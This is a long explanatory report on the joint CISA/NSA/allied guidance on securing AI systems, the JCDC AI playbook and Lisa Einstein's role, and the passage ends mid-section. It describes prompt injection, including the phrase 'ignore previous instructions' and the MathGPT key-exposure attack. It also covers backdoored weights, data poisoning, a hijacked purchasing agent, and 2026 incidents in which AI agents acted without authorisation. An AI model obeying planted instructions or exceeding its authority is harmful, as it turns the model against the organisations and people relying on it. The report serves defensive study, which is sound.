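# CISA's joint AI security guidance and Lisa Einstein's part in it

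## Lisa Einstein's post at CISA and the agencies behind the guidance

Between April 2024 and May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the cyber agencies of allied countries jointly released three documents on protecting artificial intelligence systems from attack. The first, NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), is for organisations that run AI systems built by others. The second, the JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook of January 2025, covers how companies can share information about AI security with the government. (JCDC is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with companies, other US agencies and foreign governments.) The third, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), deals with the data used to train and run AI systems.

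Lisa Einstein led CISA's work on AI from 2023 and became its first chief AI officer in August 2024. She resigned in February 2025, after the first two documents came out but before the third.

### CISA and its partners

CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security. It helps defend the networks of civilian federal agencies and coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, finance and health care whose failure would seriously harm the country. Private companies own much of that infrastructure, and CISA can rarely give them orders. Jack Cable, a senior technical adviser at the agency, said in Intel's interview *Inside CISA* that for the most part it has no "concrete authorities" and works with companies voluntarily.

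The AI guidance is also voluntary and creates no legal duty by itself. The agencies "advise" their readers, and in the 2024 document they concede that some of the measures will not suit every organisation. So the guidance depends on CISA's standing with the companies that read it, and the agency has lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

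The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency. It intercepts foreign communications and also protects the government's most sensitive networks, so its staff know how intrusions are carried out and how to defend against them. In September 2023 it set up the AI Security Center, which led work on two of the three documents. The center's stated goals are to improve the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of AI systems (keeping them secret where necessary, unaltered, and running), to ensure that their operators deal with known weaknesses, and to supply methods for detecting and responding to attacks.

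The FBI investigates computer crime. In a June 2024 CISA press release, Bryan Vorndran, then head of the FBI's Cyber Division, said its role was to share information with other agencies and companies and to pursue the attackers.

The foreign partners come from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the Australian Cyber Security Centre is part of the Australian Signals Directorate, New Zealand's centre is part of its Government Communications Security Bureau, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has a similar parent agency. All four are the public-facing arms of signals intelligence agencies, so they are more like the NSA than CISA. They bring their own knowledge of attackers, and a joint text means that a company working in several of these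 countries doesn't have to reconcile separate sets of advice.

### Some terms

In this guidance, AI security means protecting AI systems and their data from attack, such as a thief copying the model behind a chatbot. AI safety means preventing harm to people, property or the environment, such as the harm a chatbot could do by giving a patient dangerous medical advice. The two overlap when an attacker tampers with a system that people rely on, such as one that helps run a water plant.

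Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them gets the model without paying for the computing power, data and research that went into it. The NSA and its partners therefore single out the weights as a "particularly critical component to protect".

Data poisoning is deliberately altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. A model learns its rules from the examples in that data, so a spammer who slips mislabelled messages into a spam filter's training data could teach the filter to let certain messages through.

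One defence is the cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes. The publisher of a dataset computes the hash and the recipient computes it again. If the two codes differ, the data changed on the way. A hash cannot show that the original data was sound. If an attacker poisoned the file before the publisher computed the hash, the codes will still match.

### Einstein's posts and public statements

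Einstein joined CISA in 2022 as executive director of its Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. In 2023 she began leading the agency's AI work as senior adviser for AI. She seems to have held both jobs at once. When CISA announced her promotion in August 2024, it wrote that she had "also served" in the committee post since 2022.

According to Stanford HAI's profile *Lisa Einstein*, she studied physics and dance at Princeton, taught physics in Guinea as a Peace Corps volunteer, and then earned two master's degrees at Stanford, one in computer science with a concentration in AI and one in international policy with a concentration in cyber policy. As a student, she helped develop speech recognition models for three West African languages.

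CISA chose to create the post of chief AI officer. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required several federal agencies to appoint one, but CISA was not among them, according to Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer*. Einstein told the outlet that AI mattered enough to the agency's mission to justify a senior position that would "institutionalize our work". The job let her set up her own office. She oversaw CISA's own use of AI, for which the agency then listed a dozen applications, including sorting threat reports and removing personal details from shared data. She also helped infrastructure operators adopt AI safely, and guidance for outside readers was part of that work. Her job also included a pilot, required by the executive order, that tested how well AI tools could find software vulnerabilities. The White House received the results in the week of her appointment.

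Her published remarks from that week are short and general. She said that AI tools could speed up CISA's work, but that the country would get the benefits and avoid the harms only "if we all work together to prioritize safety, security, and trustworthiness". She told Axios that she aimed to "empower every single person within CISA to understand their role within AI security". In both remarks she treated AI security as a job for many people and organisations, which fits an agency that mostly works by persuasion. She did not mention the joint guidance published that April in either remark.

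In May 2024, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released a conversation with Einstein about CISA's AI plans, *CISA AI Roadmap Fireside Chat with Lisa Einstein and Caleb Sima*. On October 9, 2024, she sat on a panel called "Strengthening National Security Through AI" at the Predict2024 conference in Washington, according to *Lisa Einstein to Lead Artificial Intelligence Efforts* from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute.

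### The Roadmap for AI

The plan that she discussed with Sima is the document with which sources most firmly connect her. CISA launched its Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence on November 14, 2023, about two weeks after Biden signed the executive order. In it CISA (2023) sorted its AI work into five "lines of effort":

1. use AI responsibly in its own work;
2. "assure" AI systems, which meant helping others to adopt AI software that is secure;
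3. protect critical infrastructure from malicious uses of AI;
4. work with other agencies, foreign partners and the public;
5. build up AI expertise among its staff.

In its fourth line of effort, CISA promised to "co-develop and co-seal" guidance on AI security with other federal agencies and international partners. It proposed to measure this by the proportion of its AI guidance and policy documents that it developed with such partners. Joint authorship was thus a goal in its own right, though this measure would not show whether anyone followed the advice. CISA proposed to measure adherence under the second line of effort, where it promised best practices for buying, building and operating secure AI systems. It called all these measures "notional" and planned to work out better ones.

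In the third line, CISA committed to setting up JCDC.AI, a group within the JCDC that deals with the security of AI systems. JCDC.AI later led the writing of the playbook.

So all three documents fit the plan, but that does not show that the plan produced them. The roadmap does not mention any of the three by title, and the NSA had its own new center with its own reasons to publish. The roadmap does show that CISA had decided by November 2023 to take part in this kind of work. It also used "AI security" more broadly than the definition above, to cover the use of AI in cyber defence and the threat from attackers who use AI, as well as the protection of AI systems.

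Accounts differ on how large a part Einstein played in the roadmap. Axios reported that she "helped craft" it, and FedScoop's *CISA names Lisa Einstein as its first chief AI officer* said she had "a central role". Her Stanford HAI profile credits her with leading the roadmap's "development and implementation". Such profiles are usually based on information from their subjects, but the claim is quite believable because she was in charge of CISA's AI work that year. The roadmap names no individual author, and she could have led its development without writing it.

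### Two earlier texts

The 2024 guidance builds on two publications from the preceding winter. CISA and the British NCSC led the first, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which appeared in late November 2023. CISA (2023) counted 23 organisations that endorsed it, and the NCSC counted agencies from 17 countries besides the United Kingdom. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023), describes its guidance for four stages of an AI system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The guidelines are mainly for providers who build AI systems, and they follow the principle of "secure by design", under which manufacturers should take responsibility for security from the start instead of leaving it to their customers.

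Australia's cyber centre led the second, *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2024 for organisations that use AI. The partners listed in CISA's announcement (CISA, 2024) included agencies from Germany, Israel and Japan as well as the Five Eyes countries. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the threats it covers include data poisoning, manipulated inputs and model theft, as well as "hallucinations", the false statements that generative AI produces without an attack. Most of its remedies are ordinary IT security measures, such as multifactor authentication, tight control of privileged accounts, and logging.

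*Deploying AI Systems Securely* is for the organisations in between, which install and run a system that another company designed. It expands the last two stages of the November guidelines and includes protective measures from the Australian text.

### The three documents and the question of attribution

| Document | Date | Lead agency | US partners | Foreign partners | Einstein's post at the time |
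|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | April 2024 | NSA AI Security Center | CISA, FBI | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, United Kingdom | Senior adviser for AI |
| JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook | January 2025 | CISA, through the JCDC | NSA, FBI | Australia, United Kingdom | Chief AI officer |
| *AI Data Security* | May 2025 | NSA AI Security Center | CISA, FBI | Australia, New Zealand, United Kingdom | None (resigned February 2025) |

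Only the first document lists the cyber agencies of all five countries. Canada's is missing from the other two, and New Zealand's is also missing from the playbook.

An agency that signs a joint document endorses it, but the signature doesn't show how much of the text the agency's staff wrote. The roadmap's phrase "co-develop and co-seal" covers two different activities, and an agency might draft whole chapters, send a page of comments, or only add its seal to a finished text. Press releases are a poor guide to each agency's contribution, because each tends to emphasize its own role. When the November 2023 guidelines came out, the British announcement called them a testament to the UK's leadership, while the NSA (2023) listed itself first, ahead of the two agencies that had led the work.

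The evidence is better for *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, because CISA itself credited the NSA center. In its notice to subscribers, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), CISA said the center published the document "in collaboration with CISA", and it also puts the center first in the list of AI publications on its website.

The documents credit agencies, not individuals, so they don't show whether Einstein worked on them. She was leading CISA's AI work in April 2024 and may well have read drafts of the first document or approved CISA's contribution. But the roadmap also provided for points of contact in each division that led AI activities, and the work could have gone through one of them. Less than four months after the NSA published the guidance, FedScoop listed what CISA had done on AI "under Einstein's watch". The list included the roadmap, the vulnerability pilot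 and an exercise for AI experts, but not the guidance. A later biography, the French-American Foundation's *Lisa Einstein*, credits her with leading CISA's AI efforts but doesn't mention any document.

Einstein may still have worked on the guidance, since official texts often leave out people who did the work. CISA's press release on that tabletop exercise, in which participants talked through their response to an invented incident, doesn't mention her, but Axios reported that she facilitated it. CISA co-wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* while Einstein led its AI work, but calling her an author would require a source that says so. The case for linking her to *AI Data Security* is weaker because the agencies published it about three months after she left. They may have started drafting it before then, but that is a guess.

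## April 2024: "Deploying AI Systems Securely"

On April 15, 2024, the NSA's AI Security Center released *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, an 11-page information sheet and the center's first publication. The NSA (2024) announced it as the start of a series that would also cover data security, model testing, incident response and other subjects.

The guidance covers bought systems that an organisation runs on its own premises or in a private cloud, such as a model that a hospital installs on its own servers. The agencies exclude organisations that only use a system someone else runs. A hospital whose staff type questions into a vendor's website is excluded, for example, because it has no model to protect.

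### Securing the environment

The NSA and its partners begin with the organisation's ordinary IT, because an attacker who controls the server can reach the model without any special technique. They say whoever is responsible for the organisation's cybersecurity should also be responsible for the AI system's. Otherwise, a data science team might install a model on a machine that the security staff don't know about and that nobody patches.

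The agencies also advise buyers to require a threat model from the developer, an account of who might attack the system and how. A buyer can't easily work this out alone because it didn't build the system. The agencies advise buyers to consider security when drawing up the contract, when they have the most leverage.

The network should follow zero trust, an approach in which no user or device gets access merely because it is already inside. The system checks each request, and the organisation assumes that a breach "is inevitable or has already occurred". An intruder who steals an employee's email password should then be unable to get from the email server to the model.

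"Deploying AI Systems Securely" recommends running the model in a hardened container or virtual machine, a software environment sealed off from the rest of the server. This isolation helps stop any malicious code in the model file from spreading. The paper also recommends firewalls with allow lists, which block any incoming or outgoing connection that is not on the list.

Encryption protects the weights, outputs and logs from a thief who copies a disk, as long as the thief can't get the keys too. The agencies recommend keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device. Phishing-resistant multifactor authentication protects against an attacker who has tricked an employee into revealing a password. In a major incident, staff should be able to cut all inbound connections to the model at once.

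### Protecting the system

The NSA and its partners write that "models are software" and so can contain vulnerabilities or malicious code. They say an organisation should check the hash of each file and the developer's digital signature, which shows who issued the file, before using a model. Together, these checks reveal whether an attacker has swapped in an altered model on its way to the buyer.

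The developer's original may itself contain malicious code, so the agencies advise staff to inspect a new model in an isolated zone and scan it for such code before running it in the main network. Some common model file formats can hold code that runs as soon as someone loads the file, so just opening a downloaded model can infect a machine. The agencies recommend scanners made for AI "if and when available", which suggests that good ones were scarce in early 2024.

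A scanner that looks for code will also miss a backdoor in the weights, where training has made the model misbehave in response to a certain trigger. To find weaknesses in behaviour, the agencies recommend adversarial testing, which means giving the model inputs designed to make it fail. Such testing might find a backdoor, but it can't prove that none exists.

The organisation should keep an encrypted copy of every release so that it can roll back to the last good version if an update fails or an attacker corrupts the model. It should store the hashes and keys somewhere else, because an intruder with access to everything could alter a stored model and replace its hash to match.

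Other programs send requests to a model through an application programming interface (API). The agencies advise organisations to authenticate the API's users and check all input. Logs of inputs, outputs and errors help staff notice attempts to extract data from the model through repeated questions.

"Deploying AI Systems Securely" recommends the heaviest protection for a model's weights. The API should return only the data that a task needs, which hinders model inversion, an attack that reconstructs training data from a model's answers. The weights should sit in a separate, highly restricted zone, and the agencies suggest two-person control so that a single bribed administrator can't copy them. They also recommend protection against "emanation", stray hardware signals from which a nearby spy can sometimes recover data.

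### Operating the system

Once the model is running, administrators should work from dedicated workstations, so that malware from an email attachment is less likely to reach an account that controls the model. Outside experts should test the system before it goes live, because they may find weaknesses that the organisation's own staff overlooked. The organisation should repeat the full evaluation whenever it installs a new version of the model, since an update can introduce new faults.

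Staff should also watch for data drift, a change over time in a deployed model's input data that makes the model less accurate. The NSA and its partners treat drift as a possible sign of compromise, though it often has innocent causes.

Backups that nobody can alter preserve the logs if an intruder tries to erase the evidence. Finally, the organisation should irretrievably delete leftover models and cryptographic keys at the end of any process that exposes them, so that nobody can steal them later.

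### An example: a water utility

Suppose a water utility buys a language model that reads sensor records and maintenance reports and suggests which pumps to repair. The guidance applies because the utility runs the model on its own servers.

The utility's head of cybersecurity takes charge of the system and contractually requires the developer to supply a threat model. It includes an attacker who alters sensor records to hide a failing pump, so the utility restricts who can edit those records. Engineers then put the model in a container on a server outside the network that controls the pumps. The firewall allows through only the records, the reports and questions from staff.

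When the files arrive, one hash doesn't match. Staff download that file again, and this time the hash matches. They load the model on an isolated machine, scan it, and test it on old records from pumps that later failed. They store an encrypted copy, keep its hash elsewhere, and move the model to the live server.

Some months later, an alert shows thousands of nearly identical questions coming from one account at night. Staff block the account and discover that someone has stolen a contractor's password. The developer then releases an update, but in the utility's tests it misses two pump failures that the old version caught, so the utility keeps the old version. When the utility retires the system, it deletes the working copies and the keys.

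The 2024 document has little on what happens when a model's mistakes have physical effects. The agencies addressed that in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers the computers that control physical equipment. They prefer designs that push data out of the control network, so that the AI system has no standing connection into it. They also want people involved in critical decisions and a way to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control. They write that language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions. Under this advice, the utility's model could recommend a repair but should not set the chlorine dose.

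### CISA's contribution and the NSA's audience

Many of the measures carry a tag such as "CPG 2.F", which refers to CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals. These are voluntary minimum practices CISA developed with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. CISA described them as a "quick-start guide" to NIST's much broader Cybersecurity Framework, according to *CISA Releases Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (2022), a notice from the Association of State Drinking Water Administrators (ASDWA). The following March, CISA (2023) renumbered the goals to follow the framework, and the 2024 document uses that numbering.

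The document has tags for 15 goals, so an organisation that already meets those goals has done some of what the document recommends. The water utility could be one such organisation. In *CISA Releases Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure* (2025), WaterISAC, the body through which water utilities share threat information, encourages its members to adopt the goals.

Some of the tags fit loosely. The tag on the advice to run models in sandboxed containers points to a goal about separating ordinary accounts from privileged ones. The advice on validating a model before and during use has no tags, probably because CISA wrote the goals for ordinary IT. The tags are also out of date, since CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure* (2025) announced a new version of the goals with an added component on governance.

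"Deploying AI Systems Securely" mentions CISA's secure-by-design principle three times. The agencies advise buyers to prefer systems that follow it. If enough customers do so, developers have a commercial reason to comply. The references include four CISA publications and only one from the NSA. The contact page directs feedback and enquiries from defence contractors to the NSA, and incident reports from American organisations to CISA or the FBI. This evidence shows that the document draws on CISA's work, but not whether Einstein, then CISA's senior adviser for AI, was involved.

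The NSA said the guidance was for defence contractors and the owners of national security systems, the government systems that handle classified information or support military and intelligence work. It said the advice was also useful to anyone who brings AI into a managed environment. In its notice, CISA encouraged all organisations that run externally developed AI to apply the guidance "as applicable", without singling out either group.

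Parts of the document fit the NSA's readers much better than CISA's. A defence contractor may well have to worry about a foreign intelligence service picking up signals from its hardware. A small water utility may have only one IT employee, which makes two-person control impossible. If the utility uses a model that anyone can download, keeping the weights secret has little point, but the utility still has to stop attackers from altering them.

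### What to do first

The guidance is voluntary, so readers with small budgets will choose among the measures, and the agencies give them little help in choosing. The document ends with eight "particularly important measures", but these are in no stated order and cover most of the document. They include hardening the IT environment, validating the system, enforcing access controls and keeping up with new threats. The first is to check regularly for intruders on all devices with privileged access, which has no entry of its own in the main text.

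The agencies also write that organisations need comprehensive security measures to avoid significant gaps. That may be true, but it doesn't help the utility decide whether to buy an outside test or a hardware security module. The agencies don't estimate costs or define the "acceptable limits" that an updated model has to meet.

### Prompt injection

A bigger weakness is the treatment of prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that a language model reads, and the model follows them. The NSA and its partners mention it once, in brackets, as an example of malicious input that organisations can reduce by validating and "sanitizing" inputs. In the utility's case, a dishonest contractor could hide a line in a maintenance report that tells the model to rate a faulty pump as sound.

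The UK's NCSC, which co-authored the guidance, later published a much more pessimistic view. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, its technical director for platforms research, compared prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection by making the database treat everything a visitor enters as data. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way. It predicts the next piece of text from everything in its input, whether that came from the operator or a stranger.

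For this reason David C thinks that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated". A filter can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can reword it in endless ways. The better defence is ordinary software that limits what the system can do and that the model can't override. When a model reads text from an outsider, for example, it should have no more privileges than the outsider has. If the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model.

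This advice would make a large difference to the utility. As long as its model only suggests repairs, the hidden line leads to a bad suggestion, which an engineer can check against the sensors. If the utility also lets the model order parts or change pump settings, whoever writes the maintenance reports may be able to do the same.

By 2026, the agencies were giving similar advice about AI agents, systems that take actions with little human involvement. All the agencies behind the 2024 document except the FBI co-wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They say strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. They also advise organisations to give agents the fewest privileges possible, require human approval for high-impact actions, and use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. In one scenario,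 a purchasing agent has broad access to a company's finances. An attacker who compromises a minor tool it uses can approve payments, and the logs look normal because the payments came from a trusted agent.

The NCSC went further in August, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, it told organisations not to rely solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. It said agents should always run in a sandbox, with network access denied by default where possible, and operators should always be able to "pull the plug". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported that the NCSC plans to replace this interim advice with formal guidance.

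The 2024 advice is correct but incomplete. The agencies claimed only that cleaning inputs reduces the risk, and the containers and allow lists they recommended would also limit the damage from a hijacked model. But most of their access controls restrict access to the model, and few limit what it can reach. Even their emergency measure cuts only inbound connections, so a hijacked agent can still do harm through outbound ones. This mattered less in 2024, when fewer organisations let models act on their own.

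### Evidence of use

There is some evidence that the guidance circulated. The day after its release, Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share threat information, sent its members CISA's summary of the document's goals and advised those who use AI to get familiar with it. The website of the Illinois commission that regulates lawyers also seems to host a copy of the NSA text, although the guidance excludes organisations that only use AI run by other companies, as many law firms do.

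CISA and its partners recommended "Deploying AI Systems Securely" in December 2025 to operators who need to watch AI systems for manipulation, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors listed it as a resource in May 2026.

It is much harder to tell whether any organisation runs its models differently as a result. In its 2023 roadmap, CISA proposed measuring adherence to its best practices for secure AI, but it does not appear to have published any figures for this document.

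## June 2024 to January 2025: two exercises and the AI cybersecurity playbook

CISA itself led the second document, the JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, through the JCDC, and released it on January 14, 2025. While the April guidance covered how to protect an AI system, the playbook covers what a company should tell the government and other companies when someone attacks such a system or the company finds a weakness in it.

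CISA set up the JCDC in August 2021 so that companies and agencies could plan their defences together and share information about attacks as they happened. By May 2024 it had 321 partner organisations, according to the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Optimizing CISA's Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024). Security Magazine listed AI threats among the JCDC's three priorities for that year. CISA handled this work through JCDC.AI, which brought together AI developers, firms that sell security for AI, and infrastructure operators.

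### The two exercises

On June 13, 2024, more than 50 experts met at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, and spent four hours talking through an invented attack on an AI system. CISA kept the scenario secret at the time, as is usual, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), but later posted it on its website. Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, told the outlet that one benefit was that CISA learned who at each company would handle an AI incident, and the companies learned whom to contact in government.

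Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second exercise in San Francisco that September. The exercise simulated an incident in financial services. CISA had drafted the playbook by then, and it tested the draft with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adopting AI, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Cisco was one of the companies, according to *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts* (2025). About 150 people took part in the two exercises.

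The FBI and the NSA sent staff to the first exercise, and Brett Leatherman of the FBI's Cyber Division gave the closing remarks. The companies attending included Amazon Web Services, IBM, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, along with smaller firms such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI that sell protection for AI systems. These smaller firms are useful sources of information because they see attacks on many customers, but they also gain business when officials take the threat seriously.

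The British and Australian cyber agencies were partners in the playbook, but it is hard to tell what they added. Axios reported that foreign government offices took part in the first exercise. CISA thanked "international partners" in its January announcement but did not describe their work.

### Einstein's connection

Einstein is more closely tied to the playbook than to the other two documents. Axios reported that she facilitated the June exercise, though its article on the exercise itself did not mention her. CISA used that exercise to develop the playbook, and she was chief AI officer by the time of the second exercise.

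CISA's press releases on the first exercise and the playbook quote its director, Jen Easterly, and not Einstein. This is weak evidence about Einstein's role, because agencies usually quote their director. Romans, who ran the JCDC's day-to-day work, doesn't appear in the releases either. It is fair to credit Einstein with helping to run an event that shaped the playbook, but facilitating an exercise is different from writing the document that follows, and Easterly credited the playbook to JCDC.AI as a group.

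### What to share

The playbook is for the technical staff who respond to incidents. CISA and its partners define an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, harms or is about to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of one of three things:

- an AI system;
- another system that the AI system enables or creates;
- information stored on either.

For example, theft of a model's weights breaches confidentiality, data poisoning damages integrity, and a flood of requests that crashes a chatbot affects availability. If a company hires a tester to attack its model, the test is not an incident because the tester has lawful authority.

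CISA asks partners to share information even when nothing has gone wrong. They can report suspicious behaviour, new attack methods and trends across their customers. If five companies report the same odd login, it is probably part of a campaign that each company might miss on its own.

Partners can use a checklist once there is an incident or a known vulnerability. The playbook applies it to a real attack in 2023 on MathGPT, a public website that used OpenAI's GPT-3 language model to solve maths problems. GPT-3 turned each problem a visitor typed into a short program, which the site ran to get the answer. In a prompt injection attack, someone typed in instructions instead of a problem, and the site ran code that exposed the secret key it used to access GPT-3. The result was unusually direct for this type of attack because the site ran whatever the model wrote.

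In general terms, the site's operator could have filled in the checklist like this:

| Checklist item | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What happened and how the operator found out | Typed instructions made the site run unintended code; the person responsible reported it |
| Technical traces | The typed text, the time, and the code the model wrote |
| AI system involved | The website and the version of GPT-3 behind it |
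| Who is affected | The operator, and perhaps other sites that run code written by a model |
| Harm | An exposed key that a thief could use at the operator's expense, and a risk of crashing the site |
| Response so far | Blocked some inputs and replaced the key |

The operator had already fixed its own problem by the last row. The fourth row would help other companies most, since anyone who had built a similar site probably had the same weakness and didn't know it.

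### Who may see it

A company that reports an attack may not want its customers or rivals to know. The playbook therefore relies on the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that security teams around the world use to show how widely information may be shared. Red means only the recipients may see it. Amber lets them share it with colleagues and clients who need it, and green with the wider security community. Clear means anyone may publish it. The labels have no legal force, so the sender has to trust the recipients.

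A company can also ask CISA to share its report without naming the source. The other partners would then learn that an attacker had hijacked a maths website and how it was done, but not which website it was.

### What CISA does with a report

CISA's analysts first check that the report is accurate. They remove details that would identify the victim, then add what CISA knows from other sources. For instance, they might recognise an internet address from an earlier attack on a hospital.

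CISA can then publish an alert, warn other likely victims privately, work with a software maker on a fix, or help disrupt the attacker's infrastructure. It says it "may take" these actions, so a company that sends in a report has no guarantee of any of them.

When an incident calls for closer coordination, CISA brings the affected companies and agencies together to agree on a response. The playbook's example involves PyTorch, a free software library that many developers use to build AI models. For several days in December 2022, people who installed a preview version of PyTorch on Linux also got a malicious package with the same name as one of its real components. The malicious package sent files and other data from their machines to the attacker.

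MathGPT's operator could deal with its problem alone. PyTorch's maintainers could remove the bad package, but they could not tell every victim or check what each had lost. The victims had no reason to suspect a library they had installed from the usual place. A body that can reach hundreds of organisations at once is much more useful in a case like PyTorch's.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

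A company's lawyers may still object to sending a report. It might reveal customers' data, help someone sue the company, or look like collusion if shared with competitors. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses many of these concerns. It protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures under the law from lawsuits over the sharing, including antitrust claims. The public can't obtain the information through freedom-of-information requests, and regulators generally can't use it to punish the company.

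To get these protections, the company must first remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. To be immune from lawsuits when it shares with the government, it generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's channel. The law protects only the sharing, so customers can still sue a company that carelessly loses their records, even if it reported the attack promptly.

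It is less clear how well a law from 2015 fits attacks on AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, said the law's definitions could cover "a lot of what we need for AI", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). But he wants Congress to add newer threats, such as distillation attacks, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Each question may look like ordinary use, so a lawyer could reasonably doubt that a log of them counts as a threat indicator.

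As of early December 2026, the law is in force only until December 11, a date set by a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025. Congress has let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026) and has otherwise passed short extensions.

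A ten-year renewal of the information sharing law has support in both parties and from the Trump administration's senior cyber officials. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants to attach an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is about past conduct by the FBI and by CISA, the agency that shares its initials with the law. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of conflating the agency with the law. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year extension and the Senate version doesn't. Thirty-five business groups have asked the negotiators to keep the extension.

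If the law lapses again, companies can still follow every step of the playbook. Information they shared earlier stays protected, but new reports would not be protected in the same way, and a cautious lawyer might advise waiting. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing so far, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. This could be a particular problem for JCDC.AI, since many AI companies are young and have no long history of exchanging threat data with the government.

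### A voluntary scheme

The most obvious objection to the playbook is that it is voluntary. A company whose model has been stolen has good reasons to keep quiet, and the playbook gives it few reasons to report the theft. In *Thoughts*, a comment on the tabletop exercise, Lucas praised CISA for running the exercise but argued that "information sharing" is too broad a problem to solve as a whole. He suggested asking what each organisation lacks, because that would show what might persuade it to take part. The checklist makes the request more specific, as Lucas wanted, but it lists what CISA would like to know without addressing why a company would want to answer.

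CISA would reply that it has no power to order companies to share information, but that it does expect JCDC members to contribute. In its answers to common questions about the JCDC, it wrote that all participants should be "active collaborators" who both give and receive information. Easterly also said in June 2024 that companies were used to dealing with the government through lawyers and lobbyists, and that the JCDC was asking them to send their technical staff. If reports were compulsory, companies might well go back to sending lawyers.

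In 2022 Congress told CISA to write a rule requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA was still finalising it in September 2026 (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). The rule could compel reports that the playbook can't, at least from the companies it covers.

### Complaints about the JCDC

The playbook also depends on the JCDC working well, and some of its members had doubts. In February 2024, four months before the first exercise, five outside security professionals told Politico that they and many colleagues had stopped contributing. The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria* later summarised their complaints as mismanagement, slow responses to their tips and a shortage of technical experts. Business of Tech's *JCDC's Setback* (2024) reported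 that fear of a conservative backlash against CISA also put people off, and noted that the agency disputed the story.

Five anonymous critics are a small sample of a body with over 300 member organisations. But the size of the membership doesn't refute them, because a company that has stopped sending information still counts as a member. Monthly counts of the tips the JCDC received would show whether the critics are right.

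CISA had asked its Cybersecurity Advisory Committee to look into how the JCDC worked, and the committee reported on June 5, 2024, eight days before the exercise in Reston. It did not call for an overhaul. The people it interviewed consistently praised the JCDC, above all for the rapid exchange of intelligence after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The committee made three recommendations:

1. Spend the JCDC's time on live incidents and defence, and less on policy.
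2. Set clear criteria for joining and for staying a member.
3. Build a "smart rolodex" of partners and their skills, and test it in an exercise at least twice a year.

These are milder than the complaints to Politico, though the second and third suggest that even members found it hard to know who belonged and who could help with what. Romans told the committee that drawing on staff from across CISA and other agencies had been difficult.

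Easterly accepted all three recommendations. *Formal Response to Recommendations Provided on June 5, 2024* (Easterly, 2024) describes the JCDC.AI exercise in late September as the next test of the JCDC's coordination. So the San Francisco exercise tested both the JCDC itself and the draft playbook.

Einstein was apparently still the committee's executive director when it reported, but that is a staff post. The recommendations came from outside members led by Ron Green of Mastercard, and the report does not list her among the people who worked on it, so the criticisms should not be attributed to her.

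### AI safety and the agent incidents of 2026

The playbook excludes AI safety, arguably with good reason. CISA's job is to defend systems against attack, and its analysts could offer little help with a chatbot that gives bad medical advice when nobody has tampered with it. If companies reported every such answer, reports of real attacks would be harder to find.

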